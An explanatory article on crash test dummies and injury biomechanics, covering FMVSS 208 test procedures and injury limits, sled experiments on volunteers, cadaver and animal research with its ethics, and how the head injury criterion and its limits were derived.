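# Crash test dummies and injury biomechanics as the measuring instruments of vehicle safety regulation

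## How does a crash test turn a dummy's readings into a pass or a fail?

A crash test dummy is a mechanical stand-in for a person, with roughly the size, weight and joints of a human body. Sensors inside it record what a crash does to its head, neck, chest and legs. Regulators call the dummy an anthropomorphic test device. Carmakers use dummies to design seat belts and air bags, rating organisations use them to score new cars for buyers, and governments use them to enforce safety law. The science behind them, injury biomechanics, studies how the body moves, deforms and breaks under mechanical load.

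Governments need crash test dummies because they want to limit injuries and cannot put people in the test car. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) under a 1966 Act of Congress. FMVSS 208 is the standard for protecting occupants in frontal crashes. In 2021, those crashes killed 15,570 people in cars and light trucks and injured more than 1.1 million, according to NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023), a proposal to adopt a newer dummy.

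The purpose clause of *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2008) refers to "forces and accelerations measured on anthropomorphic dummies in test crashes". A regulator could instead prescribe how the parts of a car must behave, as FMVSS 204 does by limiting how far a crash may drive the steering column back toward the driver. In June 2026 NHTSA (2026) stopped applying FMVSS 204 to vehicles that makers certify to the frontal barrier requirements of FMVSS 208. A regulator has less need for a separate steering column rule when the crash test already has a dummy behind the wheel.

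### Preparing the dummy

FMVSS 208 contains two crash tests with a dummy the size of an average man. In one, the dummy wears a seat belt and the car hits a rigid barrier head-on at up to 35 mph (56 km/h). In the other, the dummy is unbelted and the car hits the barrier at 20 to 25 mph, at any angle up to 30 degrees either side of head-on.

The dummy is the Hybrid III 50th percentile male, which represents a man in the middle of the adult male size range. General Motors developed it, and it entered the standard in 1986. FMVSS 208 also has tests with a 5th percentile female dummy, which represents a woman smaller than about 95 percent of women, and with dummies of a six-year-old, a three-year-old and an infant. Some of these tests use a stationary car to check that the air bag itself does not hurt a child or a small adult. The standard has no dummy of an average woman. NHTSA describes the choice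 of an average man and a small woman as a "bookend" approach to the range of adult bodies.

Part 572 of the federal regulations defines each dummy through engineering drawings, instructions for assembly and inspection, and performance tests. It treats body parts separately. For the small female side-impact dummy, the contents list of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) has one entry each for the head, neck, shoulder and abdomen, two for the chest (with and without the arm) and two for the pelvis. This detail serves two properties that any measuring instrument needs: repeatability, which is agreement between repeated tests of the same dummy in the same laboratory, and reproducibility, which is agreement between different dummies of one design or between laboratories.

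NHTSA hires private laboratories to run the crash tests and supplies them with the car and the dummies. NHTSA's *Laboratory Test Procedure for FMVSS 208, Occupant Crash Protection* (2008) sets out the steps they must follow. Before every crash, the laboratory runs qualification tests, which subject the dummy to standard impacts and check that its responses fall within set limits. For the Hybrid III male, NHTSA's appendix on calibration lists a head drop, tests that bend the neck forward and back, blows to the chest and the thighs, and a test of the hip joint. The laboratory checks the calibration again after the crash, since the result would be in doubt if the dummy had broken or drifted out of calibration during the test.

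Before the test, the dummy spends 16 hours in air between 69 and 72°F, because its rubber and plastic parts change stiffness with temperature. Technicians dress it in a close-fitting cotton shirt, cotton trousers that end above the knee, and size 11 military-specification shoes. They coat the driver's nose in red chalk, the face in blue and the top of the head in yellow, so that smears inside the car will show which part of the head hit which surface. They then seat the dummy by a written positioning procedure, and NHTSA lets the carmaker's representatives measure its position before the laboratory records its own figures.

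### The crash and the seven numbers

The barrier is a block of reinforced concrete at least 6 feet high, 6 feet thick and 12 feet wide, with a sheet of plywood on its face. A cable tows the car toward it along at least 500 feet of straight, level road. The car gains its speed in the first 100 feet, at less than half the acceleration of gravity so that the dummies do not slide out of place. The dummies settle over the next 100 feet, and the car's speed steadies over the last 300. The cable then releases the car, which rolls into the barrier at a constant speed within 0.8 km/h of the target. Fifteen cameras film the impact at 1,000 frames per second.

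The average-male dummy has three accelerometers in the head and three in the chest, a load cell at the top of the neck that measures forces and bending along six axes, a gauge that measures how far the breastbone moves toward the spine, and a load cell in each thigh. Together, these instruments produce at most fifteen signals. The laboratory samples each signal at least 10,000 times a second for at least 300 milliseconds after the car touches the barrier, then filters out high-frequency noise. The procedure specifies the filter for every channel because heavier filtering lowers a signal's peaks, and several of the legal limits apply to peaks.

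A computer calculates the injury criteria from the filtered signals. Each criterion is a formula that turns dummy readings into one number meant to track the risk of a given injury. The best known is the head injury criterion (HIC), which combines the size and duration of the head's acceleration. FMVSS 208 uses a version called HIC15, which is calculated over intervals of no more than 15 milliseconds. Each criterion has an injury limit, the highest value the standard allows. NHTSA's procedure lists these limits for each dummy, and those for the average man are as follows:

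| Body region | Sensor | Injury criterion | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Three accelerometers | HIC15 | 700 |
| Neck | Six-axis load cell | Nij, which combines force along the neck with bending | 1.0 |
| Neck | Same load cell | Peak tension | 4,170 newtons |
| Neck | Same load cell | Peak compression | 4,000 newtons |
| Chest | Three accelerometers | Acceleration, leaving out peaks of up to 3 milliseconds in total | 60 g |
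| Chest | Deflection gauge | Compression of the chest | 63 mm |
| Upper leg | Load cell in each thigh | Force along the thigh bone | 10,000 newtons |

For scale, 10,000 newtons is about the weight of a one-tonne load, and 60 g is sixty times the acceleration of gravity.

The car must stay within every limit, and a good chest reading does not make up for a bad head reading. The standard sets no limit for the abdomen or for the leg below the knee, so a car can pass even if the crash would have crushed the driver's ankles. THOR, the newer dummy in NHTSA's 2023 proposal, has instruments for both regions.

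Suppose the head reading comes out at 720. NHTSA calls this an "apparent noncompliance", a term that allows for error in the measurement. The laboratory must telephone the agency within 24 hours and send a written notice, with the data sheets and plots, within 48. NHTSA can order further calibration checks of the critical sensors. If the test departed from the procedure in any respect, it is invalid, and the agency can require another with a second car equipped like the first. NHTSA does not repeat an ordinary test and supplies only one car for each test it orders, so the verdict on a model that may sell in the hundreds of thousands can rest on a single crash.

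If the failure stands, the maker must notify NHTSA, owners and dealers and remedy the fault. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) lists a maximum civil penalty of $27,168 for each violation of the Act.

### Who has to run the test

In the United States, a new model does not have to go through this procedure before it goes on sale. The 1966 Act relies on self-certification, under which the maker itself declares that the vehicle meets all the standards. NHTSA's compliance office issues no approvals or certificates. Since 1968 it has run a testing programme that picks vehicles each year and checks them after their makers have certified them.

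A manufacturer must use "reasonable care" in certifying a car, but the law does not require it to crash the car into a concrete block with a Hybrid III inside. It may use a different dummy or a different test. If NHTSA chooses that car for testing, however, the agency will follow the published procedure, and the car must pass. NHTSA (2020) restated that the test conditions in the standards govern its own compliance testing, and that a manufacturer need not even design a vehicle so that the agency can test it in the prescribed way.

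Carmakers also cannot safely rely on NHTSA's laboratory test instructions alone. NHTSA warns that the instructions are not regulations and that, to allow for test tolerances, they may set conditions milder than the standard's own. The standard covers head-on impacts at every speed up to 35 mph, but a test uses only one speed. Makers therefore have reason to aim for readings well below the limits. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, told the Australian government that the American system gives them an incentive to test with a significant "margin for error". The council has an interest in praising that system, but makers do have this incentive because NHTSA can buy any new car from a dealer and crash it.

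Most other large car markets use type approval, in which a government authority must approve a model before the maker can sell it, generally after witnessing or reviewing tests. Many countries share the technical rules through United Nations regulations. The dummies are largely the same as in American tests. UN Regulation 94 requires a crash at 56 km/h involving part of the car's front, with average-male Hybrid III dummies in both front seats. Regulation 137, in effect since 2015, requires a full-width crash at 50 km/h, with an average-male dummy in the driver's seat and a small female dummy beside it.

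A New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) publishes crash scores for buyers, but a poor score does not legally bar a car from sale. NHTSA runs the American programme, which awards up to five stars and includes a 35 mph frontal crash with the belted Hybrid III male dummy. Euro NCAP has already moved to the THOR dummy for its frontal test. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also rates cars using dummies. Carmakers probably use dummies more than anyone, since they crash prototypes long before a regulator or rating body sees the car.

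Self-certification makes consistency between copies of a dummy especially important. The carmaker certifies a car on its own evidence, and a government laboratory may later test it with another copy of the dummy. If the two copies' readings differ by more than the carmaker's safety margin, a lawful car can fail or an unlawful one pass because of which dummy was used. The 1966 Act requires standards to be stated in "objective terms", and a court once struck down a regulatory dummy for failing that requirement.

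### What stands behind a limit of 700

The test ends with a simple numerical comparison, such as whether 720 is more than 700. Earlier steps make that comparison a judgement about people. The full chain has six links, running from human tolerance through dummy response, injury criterion, risk curve and limit to the legal verdict, and is easiest to follow backward from the verdict.

The limit, which NHTSA calls an injury assessment reference value, reflects a decision about how much risk is acceptable. That decision is based on an injury risk curve, which gives the probability of an injury of a stated severity at each value of a criterion. Severity usually comes from the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), on which doctors grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), so "AIS 3+" means serious or worse. Because risk curves are smooth, a HIC of 699 is practically as dangerous as one of 701, though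 only the first passes. A car just under the limit still exposes its occupants to some risk of injury.

A risk curve is only as good as the criterion on its horizontal axis, and no criterion accounts for everything that can cause injury. HIC is calculated from the head's linear acceleration, not its rotation, so two blows that differ only in how fast they spin the head get the same score. The score therefore doesn't reflect any brain injury caused by rotation.

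The 63 mm in the table is how far a dummy's steel-ribbed chest compresses, and the same crash might compress a human chest by more or less. Biofidelity is how closely a dummy's response to an impact matches a human body's. NHTSA judges THOR to be more biofidelic than the Hybrid III, which suggests how much a pass or fail now depends on a design from the last century. A dummy can be useful without matching a person perfectly, provided that someone has worked out which of its readings correspond to which human injuries. But if its chest is too stiff under an air bag, say, and about right under a belt, no single conversion will work for both.

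The process begins with human tolerance, which is how much force, acceleration or deformation a living body can take before a given injury occurs. Because a dummy has no tissue to injure, researchers had to learn this from tests on volunteers at safe levels and on animals and human cadavers at higher ones.

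## What did experiments on volunteers, animals and cadavers establish?

Researchers cannot directly measure how much force breaks a living person's ribs or causes a concussion without deliberately injuring people, and every substitute for that experiment has limitations. Living volunteers tense their muscles and can report a headache, but tests at safe levels do not show how far above those levels injury begins.

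A cadaver has human bones, ligaments and organs, and an experimenter can apply force to it until something breaks. But its muscles are slack, and it cannot lose consciousness. It also cannot show diffuse axonal injury, which is damage to the brain's long nerve fibres, because this takes a few hours to develop after the blow (King, 2000, *Fundamentals of Impact Biomechanics*). Test cadavers also tend to be old because, as the BBC explained in 1998, cars were the only major killer of young people in rich countries, and a body that has already been through a crash is no use for this research.

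Living animals can suffer concussion and internal bleeding, but their heads and chests differ from a person's in size and shape. Researchers therefore have to convert the results before applying them to people.

### Sled rides with living people

In the 1940s, textbooks put the limit of human tolerance at 18 g. John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, tested that figure with a rocket sled in California. The sled ran along a 2,000-foot track, and brakes at the end stopped it in a fraction of a second. Volunteers had made 74 runs by June 1951, according to Popular Science's *John Paul Stapp, a Real Life Rocket (Sled) Man*. Stapp took many of the rides himself. After one of them, he set his own broken wrist while walking to the laboratory, according to Time's *The Fastest Man on Earth*, which draws on his report.

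Bushnell's official Air Force history, *History of Research in Space Biology and Biodynamics*, puts Stapp's highest load in California at roughly 46 g. Another volunteer took more than 38 g that built up much faster. Both showed signs of shock but suffered no lasting harm. Stapp also exposed chimpanzees to peaks of about 150 g without finding a lethal level.

Those stops lasted less than half a second. In New Mexico, Stapp had a longer track with water brakes, which could sustain a high deceleration for longer. On 10 December 1954 his sled reached 937 feet per second (about 640 mph) and stopped in 1.4 seconds. He spent more than a second at 25 g or above, with peaks of 35 and 40 g. He lost his sight for about eight and a half minutes and had two black eyes and bruises from the straps.

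The rides showed that a properly harnessed body can survive decelerations that doctors had thought fatal. Bushnell concludes that a secured aircraft occupant could endure any crash that the aircraft survived. Stapp drew a similar conclusion about cars. He crashed them with dummies inside, held yearly meetings on crash safety and argued for seat belts before a congressional subcommittee in 1957. Researchers later presented much of the cadaver work at the Stapp Car Crash Conference.

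The 40 g measured on a sled is the acceleration of the seat under a fit man in an elaborate harness, so it is not an injury threshold for any part of the body. To design a dummy's neck, an engineer needs to know how the head and neck move and what loads pass between them.

The Naval Biodynamics Laboratory in New Orleans collected that kind of data. Staff strapped each volunteer's torso to a seat and left the head and neck free. In runs that imitated a frontal crash, the sled shot backward from rest, so the volunteer's head swung forward relative to the chest. Weiss and Lustick, in *Guidelines for Safe Human Experimental Exposure to Impact Acceleration*, describe how the laboratory kept the runs safe. Volunteers first shook and nodded their heads as fast as they could, which showed the range of motion their own muscles could produce. Sled runs usually began within that range, at 3 g. A new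 series then rose in steps of 1 g, and staff could stop it early if the measurements looked worrying.

The hardest frontal runs reached just under 16 g for about a tenth of a second, with a speed change of 18 metres per second (40 mph). The recommended limits were lower in other directions: 7.2 g for a sideways push of similar length, and 6 g for a push from behind. The subjects were all men, and their most common complaint was headache, which could be severe for up to a minute. One man had a sore neck for two weeks, and another had pain down his arm from stretched nerves. Several fainted, some before the sled moved.

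Weiss and Lustick also describe measurements on a professional high diver, who dropped from heights of 27 to 57 feet and landed on his back on a three-foot-thick mattress. Researchers concluded from the sixteen dives and other published data that a healthy man can withstand 50 g at the chest for less than a tenth of a second.

Comparing volunteers with cadavers gives a rough idea of the gap between safe and injurious loads. For neck tension, Weiss and Lustick list 1,134 newtons from steady pulls on volunteers and 2,450 newtons as the load at which cadaver necks failed in dynamic tests. For shear force at the top of the neck as the head bends forward, volunteers reached 787 newtons and cadavers reached 1,944 newtons without damage to bone or ligament. The injury threshold for living people may not be close to the cadaver figure, because a cadaver test can miss muscle damage at lower loads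 and tensed muscle might protect the spine.

### Cadavers at Wayne State and after

Wayne State University in Detroit has studied impact since 1939 and was the first institution to test cadavers, according to Michigan Public (2014). The neurosurgeon Stephen Gurdjian and the engineer Herbert Lissner began there with the head, studying skull fracture in cadavers and concussion in animals. Their results contributed to the Wayne State Tolerance Curve, from which the head injury criterion was derived.

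Their colleague Lawrence Patrick served as his own test subject from 1960 to 1975. Jalopnik's *How Dead Bodies Save Lives Every Day On The Road* recounts that he took more than 400 sled rides and a blow to the chest from a 22-pound pendulum. His students volunteered for knee impacts of up to 1,000 pounds of force (about 4,450 newtons), less than half the thigh load that FMVSS 208 now allows in the average-male dummy. The group needed cadavers for harder impacts, and it dropped one head first down an elevator shaft to measure the strength of the skull. Some findings from this field were directly useful to carmakers, such as the speed at which a human skull went through a windshield from about 1964, which Salon's *I was a human crash-test dummy* (1999) gives as 12.9 mph.

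By the 1970s, researchers were belting whole cadavers into sleds to simulate complete crashes. *Injury to Unembalmed Belted Cadavers in Simulated Collisions* (1975) reports tests equivalent to hitting a barrier at 20, 30 and 40 mph. It put the onset of minor injury (AIS 1) at 25.5 mph, moderate injury (AIS 2) at 31.5 mph and serious injury (AIS 3) at 34.5 mph. The cadavers' injuries varied widely with age and physical condition, and were worse than those of living people in crashes of the same severity.

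Weiss and Lustick summarise another comparison from 1975, between belted cadavers and accident records. The cadavers had many broken ribs, as well as broken breastbones, collarbones and neck vertebrae, but the living crash victims did not show the same pattern. Safety limits based on such bodies would be too cautious for a healthy 30-year-old but may be about right for a frail 80-year-old.

In the 1970s, Charles Kroell of General Motors and his collaborators drove a flat, rigid disc, about 15 cm across and 23 kg in mass, into the breastbones of seated, unembalmed cadavers. They used unembalmed bodies because embalming changes how tissue responds to load. They recorded the force, the acceleration and how far the chest caved in, then performed autopsies to identify the injuries.

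The results raised doubts about acceleration as a measure of chest injury. In 18 cadavers from this line of work, acceleration at the breastbone did not track the AIS grade of the injuries, according to Weiss and Lustick. The breastbone could exceed 60 g in blows that caused less than serious injury, presumably because it is light and was struck directly. Compression as a fraction of the chest's depth tracked injury well. This is a strong reason to put a deflection gauge in a dummy's chest, although a rigid disc on the breastbone loads the ribs differently from a diagonal belt or an air bag.

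### Animals and the living brain

Researchers could not use cadavers to determine when a blow causes concussion, so they experimented on rhesus and squirrel monkeys. The results supported the theory that rotating the head injures the brain by shearing it. Researchers scaled the results to people by brain mass. If two brains have the same shape and material, the angular acceleration that produces a given shear is inversely proportional to brain mass to the power of two-thirds. A rhesus brain weighs around 100 grams and a human brain about 1,300, so a person should tolerate about 18 percent of the angular acceleration that a rhesus monkey can.

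For a human brain, this method predicted a 50 percent chance of concussion at a rotational acceleration of 1,800 radians per second squared and a rotational velocity of 50 radians per second. In the Navy's 15 g frontal runs, the volunteers' heads reached that acceleration on average at their peak, yet Weiss and Lustick report no injuries at these levels. The runs were only a partial check because the heads turned at about 35 radians per second, but the result does not support the predicted threshold. Weiss and Lustick also note that nobody had validated the conversion from monkeys to people.

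Other projects extrapolated much further from animals to humans. *Tertiary Blast Effects* (1961), a Lovelace Foundation report, describes impacts on mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits and extrapolates the death rates to a 70 kg animal. Such an extrapolation can suggest the order of magnitude of a human limit, but it is weak evidence for the exact value because people differ from these animals in build as well as size.

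Animals also had a practical advantage over volunteers because experimenters could dissect them afterwards. In 1957 Stapp's laboratory subjected a bear to a 20 g deceleration. The bear seemed unhurt, and the staff killed it to check for internal injury. King argues that developing a better head injury criterion requires more animal research, but adds that ethical and other issues limit such research.

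### From a set of curves to a response corridor

The usual design target for a biofidelic dummy is a response corridor, a band that represents the responses of human subjects to a particular impact. A dummy counts as human-like in that test if its response to the same impact stays inside the band.

Suppose a laboratory strikes eight cadavers in the chest at the same speed and records a curve of force against time for each. The researchers filter out the noise and align the curves, for instance at the moment of contact. Averaging unaligned curves would flatten the peaks just because they came at different times.

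Since the bodies differ in size, the researchers next convert each curve into the one that a body of standard size would have produced. A common method treats every body as a larger or smaller copy of the standard one, made of the same material. If the cadaver has mass m and the standard man has mass M, the ratio of their lengths is

λ = (M / m)^(1/3)

because mass grows with the cube of length. The method assumes that at the same impact speed, both bodies experience the same stress. Stress is force divided by area, so the researchers multiply force by λ². They multiply compression and time by λ, and divide acceleration by λ. For a 60 kg cadaver and a 78 kg standard man, λ is about 1.09. A force of 3,000 newtons becomes about 3,570, a compression of 60 mm becomes about 65 mm, and a peak at 20 milliseconds moves to about 22.

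This suits a sled test, in which the body's own mass creates the load. It suits an impactor test less well, because the impactor weighs the same whichever body it hits. For those tests, researchers often treat the chest as a spring of stiffness k that must stop an effective mass μ, which combines the masses of the impactor and the body. If the impact speed is v, all the energy of motion goes into the spring at the moment of greatest compression:

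½μv² = ½kx²

The peak compression x is therefore v√(μ/k), and the peak force kx is v√(μk). Researchers can use the ratios of effective mass and stiffness between the cadaver and the standard man to scale the curves.

Researchers now calculate the mean of the eight scaled curves at each instant, along with the standard deviation, which measures the spread around that mean. A typical corridor runs from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. Older corridors were often rougher, with boundaries that researchers drew around the curves by judgement.

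Scaling by mass assumes that bodies differ only in size. It cannot correct for brittle ribs, it treats extra fat as if the whole skeleton were bigger, and it gives a small woman the proportions and tissue of a man. Early dummy development relied on such scaling. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress, describes how engineers began with a midsize man and scaled to a small woman and a large man.

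A corridor drawn one standard deviation either side of the mean also excludes about a third of people at any instant, if responses follow a bell curve. The more the cadavers' responses vary, the wider the corridor and the easier it is for a dummy to stay within it. Researchers cannot always get a bigger sample by pooling old results. King describes one set of head impact tests that dropped embalmed heads onto various surfaces and another that struck unembalmed heads with a pendulum, and finds the two not directly comparable.

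Researchers also use scaled cadaver data to check human body models, which are computer simulations of a person's bones, organs and tissues. DeWitt, Marcallini and colleagues (2024), in *Determination of Postmortem Human Subject Response to Vertical Drop Tower Testing*, compared one such model with cadavers in vertical drops. The model closely matched the cadavers' peak force on the seat, at 12.7 kilonewtons against an average of 12.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4, but its load in the lower spine was more than two standard deviations too low.

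### Consent and the value of a cadaver

In 1993, Germans learned that Heidelberg University had used cadavers, including those of children, in crash tests. Klaus von Trotha, the state's research minister, pointed out that the constitution protects human dignity as well as scientific freedom. Rainer Mattern, the head of the university's forensic pathology department, replied that the tests had "saved lives of other children", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Cadavers in Car Safety Research* (2022). Another critic wanted researchers to use manikins instead, but engineers cannot make a manikin respond like a child without some evidence of how a child's body responds. Mattern's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because a benefit to other children doesn't replace the consent of the dead child's family.

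López Valdés, Mascareñas Brito and colleagues (2024) asked laboratories how they handle the ethics of cadaver tests. Laboratories usually have an independent board review the method and ask whether a dummy or a simulation would do instead. The researchers found no specific legal framework for these tests, so much depends on the laboratories' own standards. They stress informed consent from donors or their next of kin, and approval by an independent committee. It is harder to decide how specific that consent should be, because someone who donates a body to "medical research" may picture an anatomy class, and some families would feel misled to learn that the body was used in a crash sled test.

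Defenders of cadaver research often cite an estimate of the lives it has saved. King et al. (1995), in *Humanitarian Benefits of Cadaver Research on Injury Prevention*, used published data to estimate how many cadavers researchers had used in 30 years. They concluded that each cadaver used to develop and validate safety improvements had saved more than 60 lives. WapCar's *Before crash test dummies, human corpses were used in crash tests* credits the same research with preventing 8,500 deaths a year.

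The estimate credits cadavers with the improvements, but seat belts and air bags also required engineers, volunteers, animal tests, laws and drivers willing to buckle up. Some of the same designs would probably have appeared without cadaver data, though later or in a worse form. The figure also averages over decades when basic discoveries were still to be made, so one more cadaver today might add much less. King worked at Wayne State, and the paper asked other institutions to pass surplus cadavers to the few crash laboratories. But the research would be justified even if cadavers deserved only a tenth of the credit, because each one would still have saved about six people instead of 60.

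### Cadaver tests in 2025 and 2026

López Valdés and colleagues call cadavers "indispensable" until dummies or computer models fully reproduce human responses. NHTSA still pays for cadaver tests. An October 2024 workshop programme (NHTSA, 2024) includes whole-body experiments on submarining, in which an occupant slides under the lap belt and the belt presses into the abdomen.

Much of the work in NHTSA's 2026 report supports THOR-05F, a version of the THOR dummy that represents small women, for whom cadaver data are scarce. Researchers are running matched-pair tests, which apply the same impact to a cadaver and to the dummy, to relate the dummy's readings to injuries in the human body. The tests cover the chest, abdomen, pelvis, shin and ankle. Some of the chest tests use a simple sled, and others reproduce a modern car interior with advanced belts and air bags.

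To study the neck, researchers have put cadavers and dummies through sled tests that match the Naval Biodynamics Laboratory's runs with male volunteers. The tests let researchers compare small female cadavers with those men, and also show how cadaver necks differ from living ones under the same load.

Other tests respond to changes in cars and their occupants. Researchers are running crash tests on female cadavers in reclined seats, facing forward and backward, to compare the results with earlier tests on men. They are also collecting data from women aged 70 or older and from obese women, and running side-impact tests on cadavers of small women over 60 with poor bone quality. NHTSA also wants corridors for women of average size, partly to help it decide whether it needs an average female dummy.

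## How did the head injury criterion come out of a handful of experiments?

A cadaver cannot lose consciousness, so the Wayne State researchers used skull fracture as a stand-in for concussion. They drew the Wayne State Tolerance Curve from those fractures and a mixture of other evidence. The curve plots head acceleration against the duration of a blow, and blows above it count as dangerous. It slopes downward because a head can withstand a very high acceleration for a millisecond or two but much less for longer. HIC began as an attempt to turn the curve into a formula.

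The first evidence for the slope came from animal experiments in the 1950s. The group blew air onto the exposed membrane around the brain and found that the animals withstood higher pressures when the pulse was shorter, according to *Towards clinical management of traumatic brain injury* (Namjoshi, Good and colleagues, 2013). Tests on human cadavers began in 1954, when Ford commissioned drop tests to find how hard a forehead could hit a steel block. The group dropped both isolated heads and whole embalmed bodies, according to *Final Report of Workshop on Criteria for Head Injury and Helmet Standards* (Fenner, Thomas and colleagues, 2005).

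*Development of Improved Injury Criteria* (Eppinger, Sun and colleagues, 1999) explains that the Wayne State group used hospital cases to link skull fracture to brain injury. About 80 percent of patients with concussion also had a linear skull fracture, and the group inferred that the skull's tolerance to fracture was in effect the brain's tolerance to injury. That inference is weak because the 80 percent figure doesn't show whether the two injuries begin at the same load. The figure also depends on which patients doctors diagnosed. Namjoshi and colleagues put the share of human brain injuries without skull fracture or penetration at more than 95 percent. That share is probably so high in part because doctors now recognise mild injuries that they once missed.

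The drops also covered only short impacts, because a head that hits steel stops within a few milliseconds. An air bag takes much longer to stop it. According to *Development of Improved Injury Criteria* (Kleinberger, Sun and colleagues, 1998), the researchers extended the curve with results from animals, human volunteers and clinical research. The volunteers in the long-duration tests had no apparent injuries, so their results show only that the danger line lies somewhere above them. UBC Wiki's *FIB book/brain neck injury criteria* describes the line as hand-drawn.

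### Gadd's exponent and Versace's correction

Charles Gadd of General Motors wanted a single number with which engineers could compare blows of different shapes. Without some such weighting, warned Gadd (1966), in *Use of a Weighted-Impulse Criterion for Estimating Injury Hazard*, laboratory tests could rank rival designs in the wrong order. His severity index adds up acceleration over the whole blow after raising it to the power 2.5:

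SI = ∫ a(t)^2.5 dt

Here a is the head's acceleration in g and t is time in seconds. Gadd treated a score above 1,000 as dangerous to life. For a constant acceleration lasting T seconds, the index is a^2.5 × T. Setting this equal to 1,000 approximates the tolerance curve, giving 190 g for 2 milliseconds, 132 g for 5, 60 g for 36 and 40 g for 100. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by about 5.7, while doubling the duration only doubles it.

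Gadd fitted the index to the Wayne State fractures for short durations. For longer durations, up to 100 milliseconds, he fitted it to a 1959 survey of acceleration tolerance and to sled tests on primates, in which the head can accelerate without being struck. One formula therefore covered both blows to the head and accelerations that need not involve a blow.

An early check showed that the threshold was rough. In *Testing the Validity and Limitations of the Severity Index*, Hodgson, Thomas and Prasad (1970) calculated the index for nine cadavers with fractured skulls. The scores ranged from 540 to 1,760, with a median of 910, so at least five of the nine skulls had broken below the threshold. Because all nine had broken, the results could not show how many skulls would survive the same scores.

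John Versace of Ford concluded in *A Review of the Severity Index* (1971) that Gadd's logic had a deeper problem, because it could support a wide range of exponents, including infinity. A tolerance curve shows which combinations of acceleration and duration are equally dangerous, but not how fast danger grows on either side of the curve. The curve a^2.5 × T = 1,000, for example, is the same as a^5 × T² = 1,000,000. A score of 1,000 is therefore not twice as bad as a score of 500 in any medical sense.

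Versace also noted that the Wayne State curve used average acceleration, whereas Gadd's integral gives extra weight to peaks. For a blow whose acceleration rises evenly to a peak and falls evenly to zero, Gadd's index is 62 percent higher than the figure calculated from the average. Versace proposed a formula based on the average. NHTSA modified the formula to agree better with the long-duration volunteer tests and proposed it in 1972 as the replacement for Gadd's index.

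### How the formula works

The head injury criterion is

HIC = max { [ (1 / (t₂ − t₁)) ∫ a(t) dt ]^2.5 × (t₂ − t₁) }

with the integral running from t₁ to t₂. The input a(t) is the size of the head's acceleration at each instant, which a computer combines from the three accelerometers. The computer picks a start time t₁ and an end time t₂, averages the acceleration between them, raises the average to the power 2.5 and multiplies by the length of the interval in seconds. It repeats this for every permitted pair of times and keeps the largest result.

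Searching for the time interval with the highest score prevents a period of low acceleration after a sharp blow from lowering the result. Suppose a head undergoes 100 g for 10 milliseconds and then no acceleration for another 10. Over the full 20 milliseconds, the average acceleration is 50 g and the score is 354. The search selects the first 10 milliseconds, which give a score of 1,000.

NHTSA has used three versions of this rule, which differ in the longest interval the computer may search and in the limit. Three constant blows show how much that matters:

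| Blow | Any interval, limit 1,000 | Up to 36 ms, limit 1,000 | Up to 15 ms, limit 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 g for 3 ms | 827, pass | 827, pass | 827, fail |
| 60 g for 36 ms | 1,004, fail | 1,004, fail | 418, pass |
| 40 g for 100 ms | 1,012, fail | 364, pass | 152, pass |

In the middle row, 60^2.5, or about 27,900, is multiplied by 0.036 seconds for the second version, which the blow just fails, and by 0.015 seconds for the third, which it easily passes. Real blows are never this regular. A deceleration of 60 g for 36 milliseconds would stop a head travelling at 47 mph, which is faster than the car in any FMVSS 208 crash test.

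### Why NHTSA changed the window and the limit

Without a limit on the time interval used to calculate it, HIC was dangerously high for long, gentle decelerations that people were known to survive. If Stapp's head slowed at the same rate as his rocket sled in 1954, his HIC would have been over 3,000.

In 1986 NHTSA capped the interval at 36 milliseconds. It had also considered 17 milliseconds, but that cap would have cut the failure rate in the crash tests then available from 46 to 35 percent, and the agency did not want to relax the standard that far without also lowering the limit. The 36-millisecond cap was a compromise that let the average acceleration in a long event reach 60 g.

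In 1998, NHTSA still proposed to keep that rule. The carmakers' association, AAMA, argued for a 15-millisecond interval and a limit of 700, which Canada already used. It pointed out that in the original fracture data, no specimen with a HIC interval longer than 13 milliseconds had suffered a fracture or brain damage. It also cited volunteers in air bag tests who had scored more than 1,000 on the 36-millisecond version without brain injury or fracture.

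NHTSA accepted the proposal in 1999, after checking that it would not weaken the standard overall. In 295 crash tests from its rating programme, 260 cars passed both versions, 18 failed both, ten failed only the new version and seven failed only the old one. The two versions give the same score for short, hard blows, so for those the change only lowered the limit from 1,000 to 700. Eppinger and colleagues justified this stricter limit partly by citing HIC's "somewhat uncertain relationship with brain injury". The new rule entered FMVSS 208 in 2000.

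Children's limits rested on even less evidence. If a child's head were just a smaller adult head, it would tolerate a higher HIC, because the tolerable acceleration rises as the head gets smaller. On that assumption, the old adult limit of 1,000 becomes 1,344 for a one-year-old. Adjusting for the softness of a child's skull bone instead gives 138. A third method, which uses the strength of tendon in place of that of the soft joints between an infant's skull bones, gives about 660.

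For the 15-millisecond version, NHTSA adopted AAMA's method, which assumes that brain tissue strengthens with age in the same way as a tendon in the heel. The resulting limits were 390 for the one-year-old dummy and 570 for the three-year-old. NHTSA's own computer simulations of skull fracture had suggested 200 to 300 for the one-year-old and 300 to 400 for the three-year-old. Both adopted limits were more lenient than these ranges, though the agency called the methods approximately equivalent.

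The small female dummy got the same limit as the average-sized male dummy, although adjusting for head size alone would have raised it to 779. NHTSA had no data comparing the strength of women's and men's skulls, and assumed that women's lower bone density would cancel out the benefit of a smaller head.

### The risk at a score of 700

NHTSA's risk curve comes from 54 head impacts on cadavers, which Prasad and Mertz assembled in 1985. They include drops onto rigid and padded surfaces, sled tests into windshields, and drops with helmets on. The lowest score with a fracture was 450 and the highest without one was 2,351, so skulls differ greatly in strength. In 1993 Hertz fitted this curve to the results:

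P(skull fracture) = N[(ln HIC − 6.96) / 0.847]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the middle of a bell curve into a probability. The formula gives a 47 percent chance of skull fracture at a HIC of 1,000 and 31 percent at 700. Although the safety standard allows a risk of about one in three, most cars did far better. In 40 compliance tests on vehicles from 1996 to 1999, the average score was 222 for drivers and 239 for passengers, which corresponds to a risk of about 3 or 4 percent.

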